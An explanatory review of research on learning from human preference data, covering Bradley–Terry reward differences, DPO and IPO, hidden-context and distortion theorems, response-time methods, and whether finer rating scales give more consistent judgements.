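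An experiment at Microsoft Research shows that people can give a lower rating to a tool that improves their work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, recruited 297 adults in the United States to write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client company. For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to a writing assistant with extra planning panels. Before the assistant produced a draft, these panels presented questions about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve, and which arguments and structure to use. The other 144 used the same assistant without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

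GPT-5.4 scored the briefs on seven criteria, each from 1 to 4. Before scoring, the researchers removed the formatting because they had found that headings and layout affected the scores. People with the panels scored 0.089 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.155. They also scored 0.070 points higher on the second brief, which they wrote without the panels. Yet after the first brief, they rated the AI tool's helpfulness 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.77 in the other group. They also felt less in control.

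The improvement in quality was small, about 0.3 standard deviations on the first brief, and GPT-5.4's scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores. The human raters found a larger improvement, 0.44 points on the first brief, but they scored only a sample of the briefs and saw them with their formatting. The researchers did not preregister the study, which left them freer to choose how to analyse it. Still, both human and automated scores were higher for the panels on both briefs, so the improvement is probably real.

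People with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 in the other group, and found the work more demanding, so someone who wanted to finish quickly could reasonably give a lower rating. But they could not see how their brief would have turned out without the panels, and some possible benefits appeared only afterwards. Three days later, 65% of the panel group could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group, although only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

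Kewenig and colleagues asked people to rate helpfulness on a five-point scale, so the result can't be due to having only two options. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might have hidden the difference entirely, because both averages were above 4 and most people in both groups would probably have pressed thumbs-up. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, but a company that did, or that used them to choose between the two versions, would have favoured the one that produced slightly worse briefs.

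*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) gives an example closer to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Participants wrote about gratitude with an AI aid that offered guiding prompts, and 110 of them rated at least one prompt. Those who liked a larger share of the prompts reported a better experience with the tool, but likes were not significantly associated with short-term changes in well-being. A study of this size could easily miss a weak association, so likes may still be slightly informative about well-being.

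For the tenant, a binary question would be enough if it came at the right time. If the company asked a month later whether the landlord had returned the deposit, it would learn more about the email's usefulness from a yes or no than from a five-star rating on the day. It still wouldn't know whether the email was the reason, and fewer people would probably reply.

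## Can many binary answers show how much better one response is?

Thousands of clicks together might show how strongly people prefer one response to another, even though a single click doesn't. The usual defence of binary feedback is that people choose less consistently when two responses are close in quality. If 55 out of 100 people pick response A over response B, A is probably slightly better, and if 95 do, A is probably much better. A developer could then measure preference strength by the share of people who choose a response, without asking anyone to state it.

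It is plausible that people choose more consistently when they think one response is much better. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* support this, since people stuck to their "much better" choices more reliably than to their "slightly better" ones. It is harder to tell whether the share of answers that pick one response over another measures the kind of strength that matters for training.

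### From shares to reward differences

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a reward difference into the share of people who choose the better response. Solving it for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share choosing A and log is the natural logarithm.

| Share choosing A | Reward difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
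| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | infinite |

The difference depends heavily on the few people who disagree with the majority. Raising the share who prefer one response from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the difference, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though fewer than one person in a hundred has switched.

### A spelling mistake and dangerous advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of responses in which nearly everyone would choose the better one. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. If the better response wins 99% of choices in both pairs, the formula gives each pair a reward difference of about 4.6, even though the better response in the second pair might prevent a death.

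This wouldn't matter if the chat model could make both improvements, because the feedback would only need to identify the better response in each pair. But a model has limited capacity, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point limits it further, so training makes some answers better and others worse. If the two improvements receive the same reward, training will give up one medical correction to fix two spelling mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum base an impossibility theorem on trade-offs like this one.

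The labellers in this example know that the medical error matters more, and would say so if the developer asked. The problem therefore comes from having only two options. A different problem, which a finer scale wouldn't fix, arises if labellers can't spot the medical error. If only 70% of them choose the accurate answer, the reward difference for the medical error is 0.85, less than a fifth of the difference for the spelling mistake.

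Developers could learn something about the relative size of these gaps from choices alone by asking people to compare answers to different prompts. Suppose the spelling mistake is in a recipe, and people prefer the accurate medical answer to the correctly spelled recipe, the correctly spelled recipe to the misspelled one, and the misspelled recipe to the dangerous advice. The medical gap must then be larger than the spelling gap, because both recipes rank between the two medical answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt, and calculates that answers to different prompts should differ more in reward on average. But this is an odd question to ask users, because someone who asked for a recipe has no use for medical advice and may not know what it would mean for one answer to be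 better than the other.

### Most pairs get only one judgement

Whitfill and Slocum also point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so there is no share to put into the formula. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the observed share as p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of randomly drawn people who judge a pair and p is the true share. With one judge, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, whatever the true share.

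The stronger a preference is, the more binary judgements it takes to measure its strength. To estimate a reward difference with a standard error of 0.5, a developer needs about 16 judgements if people split evenly, about 400 if they split 99 to 1, and about 4,000 if they split 999 to 1.

A reward model doesn't estimate each pair separately, so it can combine judgments from similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one answer contains a wrong dose. One person judges each pair, and the judges prefer the correct answer in 950 of them. A reward model that represents these pairs similarly can learn a reward difference of about 2.9 for all of them, just as if 1,000 people had judged one pair. This is why the size of a learned reward difference is not arbitrary.

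But how well pooling works depends on how accurately the reward model identifies similar pairs. If it treats a tenfold overdose and a trivial rounding error as alike, both get the same reward difference. Pooling also doesn't help with the spelling example, where the developer could know both shares exactly and still get equal rewards.

Tests suggest that reward models recover the share of annotators who prefer each response rather poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared the reward differences that models predicted for pairs on which annotators agreed and disagreed. The differences were similar, even when the researchers trained the reward model on every annotator's label. If pooling had worked well, they should have been much smaller for the disputed pairs.

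*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be, then trains a reward model to give the stronger ones larger differences between the two responses' scores. The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses, using agreement among annotators as the measure of strength. The reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It also matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

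Shares are therefore useful when a developer has them, and ordinary training ignores some of the information they contain. But a developer who currently buys one judgement per pair would have to buy four, and needing 30% fewer pairs would save far less than the extra judgements cost.

### When everyone agrees

The last row of the first table causes trouble in training. As the section on DPO explained, the best possible chat model multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(difference/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Putting in the difference from the formula above gives a multiplier of

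(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.5, the odds rise 16-fold if 80% of people choose A and about 9,800-fold if 99% do. If everyone chooses A, the multiplier is infinite for any β, and the model should never produce B again. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty weakens as choices approach unanimity and has no effect when they are unanimous.

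Unanimous votes are common when there are few judges. If 80% of people would choose A, three judges will all choose it about half the time. In a dataset with only one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this than DPO because its separate reward model never fits the data perfectly. Developers also deliberately restrain the reward model during training, so it gives the winner a finite lead even where an infinite one would fit the labels best. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can limit the damage by stopping training early.

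The researchers propose an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the log-odds, which have no upper limit, with the share itself, which can't exceed 1. For each recorded choice, IPO measures how far training has raised the winner's log-odds over the loser's, compared with the starting model, and minimises

(increase in log-odds − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as training widens the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. IPO's loss starts to rise again once that gap has grown by more than 1/(2β) relative to the reference model, so training then narrows it.

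Suppose a model starts by giving two responses equal probability, and everyone prefers the first. DPO moves the first response to 100% whatever the value of β. IPO moves it to 73% with β = 0.5 and to 62% with β = 1. In a small simulation with three possible responses, one comparison of each pair and a clear overall winner, DPO gave the winner all the probability at every setting of β, while IPO stayed closer to the starting probabilities when β was larger. The researchers did not test either method on a language model in this work.

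IPO prevents a single vote from producing an unlimited reward, but it doesn't recover preference strength. For pairs judged once, the target is always 1/(2β), so the spelling correction and the medical correction again get the same increase. The size of that increase depends on the developer's choice of β, not on the labellers' judgements.

### When people want different things

The defence so far assumes that everyone has the same preference and that disagreement is noise. If people want different things, the response with the larger share of choices can be the wrong one. In the first row of the table below, 60% of people gain 1 from getting A instead of B, while the other 40% gain 10 from getting B instead of A. In the second row, the 60% gain 10 from getting A and the 40% gain 1 from getting B. In both rows, everyone chooses the response that benefits them.

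| 60% of people | 40% of people | Share choosing A | Average benefit of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better by 1 | B is better by 10 | 60% | −3.4 |
| A is better by 10 | B is better by 1 | 60% | +5.6 |

In both cases, A wins the vote and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.4. Yet in the first case, B has a much higher average benefit than A. Collecting more votes can't distinguish the cases, because the two populations produce the same votes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that no method can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

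Their example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

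Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a student's income. They prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With only two responses, this is the same as a majority vote, but adding a third can change which of the two ranks higher.

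Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% against B and 60% against C, so its average is 60%. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though A beats both B and C. Without C, it would have put A first, although nobody prefers C to B. In real training, C could be any other response the chat model happened to write.

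The Borda count crudely measures how strongly a person prefers one response to another by counting how many other responses they rank between the two. In this example, the minority place C between B and A, while the majority place nothing between A and B, so the minority's preference counts for more. That may be right if the minority care more, as in the first row of the table. But in the second row they care much less, and the Borda count still ranks B above A, even though the majority prefer A and A has the higher average benefit.

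Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses in the same order as their average benefit when disagreement behaves like random noise, provided the noise is independent for each response and has the same reasonably ordinary distribution, such as a bell curve. The ranking can go wrong when a response matters a great deal to some people and little to others, like the information about grants. Even then, average benefit is not obviously the right goal. The researchers warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

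These theorems assume unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count approximates what developers get.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose distributional preference learning, a way to find out where hidden context matters. The reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people judged the response differently because of context the model wasn't given. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context.

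They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no labels showing which instruction applied to which pair. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected the mixture without those labels.

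The researchers then used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious. They gave it prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data gave the harmful response a higher score 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness choices was only two percentage points lower.

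This is a useful warning system, but it can't distinguish between the two rows of the earlier table, because they produce identical choices. It also can't distinguish differences of taste from carelessness, because both count as hidden context.

### Could response times reveal strength?

Researchers have looked for a measure of preference strength that developers can record without asking another question, and the most studied is how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choices between two options, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. When the options are closer in value, the evidence moves more slowly towards the better one, so the person takes longer and makes more mistakes. If response times are ignored, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

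Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple consequence of the model:

difference in value = threshold × average choice / average time

Here a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and the decision time excludes reading. Decision times add the most information when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found. A developer would need thousands of choices to notice the share choosing A rise from 99% to 99.9%, but the model predicts that the average decision time would fall by about a third. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error when using only choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding decision times greatly slows this growth.

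The method beat choice-only training in every setting tested, including a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But the tests simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model itself, using an existing image-scoring model in place of people's tastes. They confirm that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but they don't show whether people behave that way.

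Response times could also help when people want different things. In the first row of the earlier table, the 40% who gain 10 should choose quickly and the 60% who gain 1 should choose slowly, while in the second row the pattern should reverse. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times can recover the average preference of a varied group, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold; otherwise, an impatient person could be mistaken for someone with a strong preference.

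Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 real choices by 98 people, who picked between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. The researchers measured how closely each method's estimate matched the group's average preference, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Their method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is tiny, and choosing between sums of money involves much less reading than choosing between chatbot answers.

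In *ResponseRank*, simulated response times let the method match ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. In the one test on real chatbot comparisons, however, response times from MultiPref were a poor guide to preference strength. The researchers compared times only within each annotator's own work, so differences in personal speed can't explain the failure. They suggest that MultiPref's extra questions, which asked annotators to rate and justify their preferences, obscured the time spent choosing. A simpler task might give better results, but so far the evidence that response times work for chat is only theoretical.

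Reading behaviour may also carry information about preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. With these records, a reward model predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, up from 55% with the text alone. This helps identify the preferred answer, but not how much better it is. People also tend to spend longer reading an answer they like, which makes response times harder to interpret. A slow choice could mean that someone was torn between two answers or that they were enjoying one of them.

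Even accurate measurements of decision time might not solve the spelling example. People can spot a misspelled word at a glance, but a careful person would stop to check medical advice. If the developer assumes the same threshold for both decisions, the quick choice looks like the stronger preference, so the spelling correction gets the larger reward.

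## What do the impossibility proofs establish?

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a training method given only ordinal comparisons of responses can't always pick the model its developer would most want, as the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice illustrate. Two other proofs from 2025 concern questions that a model can't tell apart and users who want different things. All three proofs hold no matter how many comparisons a developer collects, but they differ in how large a loss they predict and how easily a developer can avoid it.

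### One set of comparisons, two best models

The theorem is about preferences between whole models. A developer ranks models, and π ≿ π′ means that model π is at least as good as model π′. Training can reach only some models, called the feasible set F. Each entry in the dataset D gives a prompt, two responses to it and which response is better. A training method f takes D and F and returns a model from F. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no f satisfies

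f(D, F) ≿ π for every π in F

for every feasible set and every ranking a developer might have.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, model 2 answers the second better, and they give the same answers to everything else. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Each comparison concerns a single prompt, so the developers produce identical data no matter how many comparisons they make. The method must therefore return the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they don't prefer.

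Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100 over model B, but loses 0.2 on each of the other two. The last column adds a second developer, perhaps the maker of a copy-editing tool, who agrees about which model does better on each prompt but cares much less about medicine.

| Prompt | Better model | A's gain over B, first developer | A's gain over B, second developer |
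|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | +100 | +0.2 |
| Second prompt | B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | +99.6 | −0.2 |

A finer scale would help only if it were cardinal. With two responses to each prompt, a full ranking contains no more information than a binary choice, and star ratings are normally ordinal too. The developer needs a scale whose unit means the same on every prompt, though its zero point can differ between prompts.

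The theorem doesn't rule out every binary question. "Which of these two models do you prefer overall?" has two possible answers, and either would settle the case in the proof. Whitfill and Slocum put this question to labellers about models that differed on only three prompts. They think a labeller might need weeks to decide between two complete chat models. So the limitation comes from asking about two responses to the same prompt, which is what chat products do.

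To look for trade-offs between prompts in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the examples ended higher than it began. This shows that training made some answers worse, but not that this was unavoidable. Overfitting could produce the same pattern, and a larger model might have improved on all 100.

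The word "always" also makes the theorem easier to prove than it may sound, since a single failure is enough. The theorem does not show how often a method picks the wrong model or how much worse that model is.

### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify the loss. They treat a language model as a collection of "circuits", or ways of answering that it learned in its first stage of training, plus a router that sends each query to a circuit. Preference training changes only the router. The router can't tell all queries apart, so it has to treat many of them alike. Choosing a circuit for such a group resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the circuits are candidates.

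In the simplest example, the model can't tell three queries apart. Circuit A is best on two of them and worst on the third, circuit B is worst on those two and best on the third, and circuit C is second on all three. The table shows the example with two possible sets of values for C.

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
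| C, if nearly as good as the best | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, if barely better than the worst | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every comparison has the same result whichever set is true. Standard preference learning ranks by Borda count, so it picks A in both cases and is wrong if C is nearly as good as the best.

The Borda count usually helps compromise candidates, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe C as a compromise candidate and blame the Borda count for passing it over. Adding two mediocre circuits that rank just below C on every query, but above the worst circuit, would let C beat A by 9 points to 8, even if C were worth only 0.1 per query.

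The general theorem covers every combination of training method and pretrained model. For each one, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best possible model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. This holds even if the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons and can request new ones during training.

A simplified version with 100 circuits shows why. The queries fall into ten groups, mixed so thoroughly that each group makes up about a tenth of any batch the router treats alike. Circuit 1 is best for the first group, circuit 2 for the second, and so on. The comparisons don't indicate that any group has more at stake than another. No matter how the method divides its choices among these ten circuits, at least one gets no more than a tenth of them.

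Suppose this neglected circuit is worth almost 1 on its own group of queries, where every other circuit is worth almost nothing. On all other queries, every circuit is worth about 0.01. These values fit the comparisons, but the trained model averages at most about 0.02 per query. A model that always used the neglected circuit would average at least 0.1, or five times as much. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups, the factor would be about 50.

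We can learn little about any actual chatbot from these factors, because nobody knows how to count its circuits. Splitting one circuit into two near-copies would raise the count without changing what the model can do. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) raises a similar problem with voting results that depend on the number of candidates. It derives limits that depend on the number of features instead, but must assume that each voter's benefit is a weighted sum of those features.

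Zhao and colleagues show that when people make random errors, the kind of error determines whether choice shares reveal the missing preference strengths. If the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of the two values, the shares reveal only the ratio of the values. People would choose the better response 99% of the time whether the two were worth 1 and 0.01 or 0.001 and 0.00001. With this kind of error, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of circuits rather than to its square root.

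If the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their values, as standard RLHF assumes, unlimited comparisons can reveal the size of each gap. Zhao and colleagues answer that developers can't check which assumption is right. They also doubt that labellers' mistakes on reasoning tasks show how much an answer matters, and the spelling example is a good reason to share that doubt.

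### Why reasoning might suffer most

Zhao and colleagues argue that preference data mainly suppress robust strategies, which do fairly well on nearly everything but have a drawback on easy cases. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops, rechecks a step and tries again. This corrects some answers but makes the rest longer. A model often can't identify which questions need backtracking, so it has to apply a general level of caution. On a small set of problems, they found that the vast majority of backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 corrected nothing.

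Suppose we compare direct answers with backtracking on ten questions. On nine, the direct answer is right and slightly more pleasant to read, and on the tenth, only backtracking finds the right answer. Backtracking loses nine of the ten comparisons, even if the tenth question matters more than the other nine together. This puts it in the same position as circuit C. Zhao and colleagues put error correction, checking and planning in the same class, so they expect preference training to discourage most reasoning behaviours.

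The researchers tested part of this argument with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote many answers to questions from two test sets, MATH and LiveBench. For each question, they paired the shortest correct answer that didn't backtrack (the direct answer) with the longest correct answer that did. Gemini 2.0 Pro then chose between them under instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT's labellers. It chose the direct answer by 78% to 22% on MATH and by 52% to 41% on LiveBench. When the researchers paired the shortest answer of each kind instead, it still chose the direct one more often, by 72% to 28% and 56% to 44%, so length wasn't the main reason.

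The judge was a language model, so human labellers might choose differently. A bigger weakness is that both answers in every pair were correct, which excludes comparisons where backtracking reaches the right answer and the direct attempt doesn't. The experiment therefore shows that the judge preferred direct answers when both were correct, but not that backtracking would lose overall.

The argument also matters less for mathematics than it once did, since developers can now train models on answers that a program checks. It matters more for the tasks that Zhao and colleagues hope to improve, such as research reports, trip planning and creative writing, but they didn't test any of these. If labellers see only the final report, they have no reason to mark down the backtracking that produced it.

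### How much can disagreement cost?

In both proofs so far, there is one right set of values, and the comparisons fail to reveal it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who want different things, as in the Pell Grant example. They measure the loss with a ratio from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average benefit ÷ average benefit from the trained model

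A method's distortion is the highest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the benefit they could have had. The square-root factor from Zhao and colleagues is also a distortion.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in reward replaced by s times the difference in that user's own benefit. The number s measures how reliably people choose what benefits them. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the drift penalty. They consider one prompt at a time and assume that the model can adapt fully to each, so trade-offs between prompts don't arise.

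If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

even with unlimited users. The proof balances a small group with a lot to gain against a large group with little to lose. For example, 19% of users gain 1 from response A and nothing from any other response, while the other 81% gain 0.1 from every response except A. If s is 4.6, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 39% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. All other pairs split evenly too. The developer sees nothing but ties and can't find A by any method, although its average benefit is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

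The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens. The minority has ten times as much at stake as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time, rather than giving each response its own reward. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent under these assumptions, have a weaker guarantee.

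| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning: highest possible distortion | RLHF and DPO without a drift limit: distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 3.5 | 12.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes reveal how much they care. If everyone always picks the response that benefits them most, the limit becomes infinite. If instead every comparison came from one person who made fresh random mistakes each time, the developer could recover that person's values and the distortion would be 1. With two or more comparisons from each user, an elaborate method might do better by tracking which answers came from the same person, but RLHF and Nash learning would not.

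A limit on drift leaves the guarantee for Nash learning unchanged but can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in s. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, nearly all comparisons set A or B against a third response, C. Most users love C, but the starting model hardly ever writes it, and the drift limit prevents training from making it common. The trained model can therefore only favor A or B. Most users would gain a little from A, and a tiny minority would gain a lot from B. Both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of the minority's support. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and the chat model learns to write B, although A would do far more good on average.

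The bad case for RLHF requires the compared responses to be very different from what the model normally writes. Usually the model writes those responses itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do then. A developer that trains on votes from Arena, where the answers come from many companies' models, may be closer to the bad case.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All of these figures describe worst-case populations or goals. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on data that was not designed to produce it. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one choice per person, always for the coffee the person had rated higher. The theory guarantees nothing here, because the choices contain no mistakes. The researchers then trained on the choices and used the ratings to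 check the results in six overlapping groups, one of which included everybody.

For Nash learning, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so this group got about 78% of the benefit it could have had. A method that could give different mixtures to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen kinds of reader, and the figures were 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the other method.

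These losses are far from infinite, but they aren't trivial. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, better than Nash learning. Training on everyone's choices had raised the average benefit but made several groups worse off. However, using four coffees limited how large the losses could be, since none of them is as harmful as a tenfold overdose. The researchers also treated the ratings as cardinal, which they may not be.

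Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a more optimistic theoretical result. They assume that the true reward of every response is an independent draw from the same bell curve. With enough well-chosen comparisons, a developer can then get close to the largest average gain that the drift limit allows, even if people's choices are noisy. This works because, in a large sample from a bell curve, a draw's rank almost determines its value. For example, the best of 1,000 draws is usually about three standard deviations above the average.

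Assuming a single bell curve removes the difficulty that Whitfill and Slocum point out, because no prompt then has higher stakes than any other. So the two results are compatible. Comparisons can be enough to find good answers when mistakes are about equally serious on every prompt, but they can fail when a few mistakes are far more serious than the rest.

*GOPO* (2026) goes further and discards the sizes of learned rewards, on the grounds that they are often biased. It argues that training on the rank order of responses can be enough to improve a model. That may well be true, and none of the proofs rules it out, since a model can improve a great deal without becoming the best one available. But ranks alone can't determine how to make trade-offs between prompts.

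### Can developers supply the missing weights?

Developers don't have to train on comparisons alone. In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, the missing preferences are the developer's own, and a developer can tell without labellers that medical advice matters more than spelling. In the example, if every win counts as 1, model B beats model A by two prompts to one. Multiplying the medical reward by anything above 2 puts model A ahead. The true ratio is 500 to 1, so even a very rough weight is enough to pick the right model.

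The effect of the weight depends on how the developer applies it. Collecting more medical comparisons makes the reward model more accurate about medicine but doesn't systematically widen its reward gaps, which depend on the share of people who choose each response. Using more medical prompts in the reinforcement learning phase helps when improving one answer makes another worse. But it adds to the drift penalty on those prompts too, so it doesn't change the ideal balance between a good and a bad answer to any one of them. Multiplying the medical rewards does change that balance, because the chat model can then move further from its starting point to avoid a medical error.

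A separate safety reward has a similar effect. The developer adds a second score, on a scale of its own choosing, to the score learned from preferences. OpenAI's mixture of reward signals works this way, and its weights are in effect cardinal judgements made by the company instead of by users. The theorem still holds with such a reward, but it matters much less in practice, at least for dangers the developer has thought of.

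A weight for each topic still doesn't separate serious differences between answers from trivial ones. Two answers to a question about painkillers may differ in the dose or only in the friendliness of the first line, and a medical weight enlarges both differences equally. The developer would need a safety reward that can recognise a wrong dose. Zhao and colleagues, who want training to discover useful strategies that nobody has identified yet, make a related objection about reasoning. A developer could tell labellers to reward backtracking only after learning that it is useful.

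They suggest a simpler instruction, to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the three-prompt example, labellers would declare ties on the two minor prompts, so the medical prompt alone would decide the result. The tie is a third option that serves as a crude measure of preference strength. This works only where a rough division into important and unimportant differences is enough.

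Weights on prompts don't help with the disagreement that Gölz and colleagues study, because it is among users answering the same prompt. The developer would need to know how much each user stands to gain. A company whose users have accounts knows something about them. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response, provided the drift limit allows the model to give it. They also prove that the original limit still applies if the account information is unrelated to what people want.

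## Would finer rating scales give better data?

A developer could ask raters how strong their preference is instead of estimating it from many choices. Raters could mark how much better one response is, or score each response on a scale. This helps only if they use the extra options consistently. Someone may give one response a five and another a six, then reverse the scores the next day.

### Scores and choices often disagree

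In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in two formats. Thirteen workers scored single responses from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both responses and picked one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three workers' answers in each format, then checked whether the higher-scoring response was also the one workers picked.

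| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27% |
| Equal in both formats | 13% |
| Equal in one format, a winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

The formats matched on 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance. But most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and the researchers probably created some of those ties by rounding average scores to whole numbers. For example, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5.

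The workers also disagreed a lot when they used the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared the pooled choice of three workers with the choice of a fourth and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one of the two was "equal". By the same rule, scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time. Changing the format therefore caused little more disagreement than changing the person. It probably caused some, because the comparison between formats pooled three people on each side, which should have raised agreement.

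In another test, the researchers kept the seven-point scale but showed people both responses together. For 58% of 500 pairs, these side-by-side scores gave a different result from the scores people had given each response separately. Both sets used seven options, so having only two options can't explain the mismatch. Much of it may again be ordinary disagreement, but seeing a second response also seems to change what people pay attention to.

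For example, one task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, featuring two people and the word "peeling". Neither response included a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who scored the responses separately gave the shorter one 4 and the longer one 2, because the longer one broke more of the instructions. Separate scores are probably the better guide here if the developer wants a model that follows instructions.

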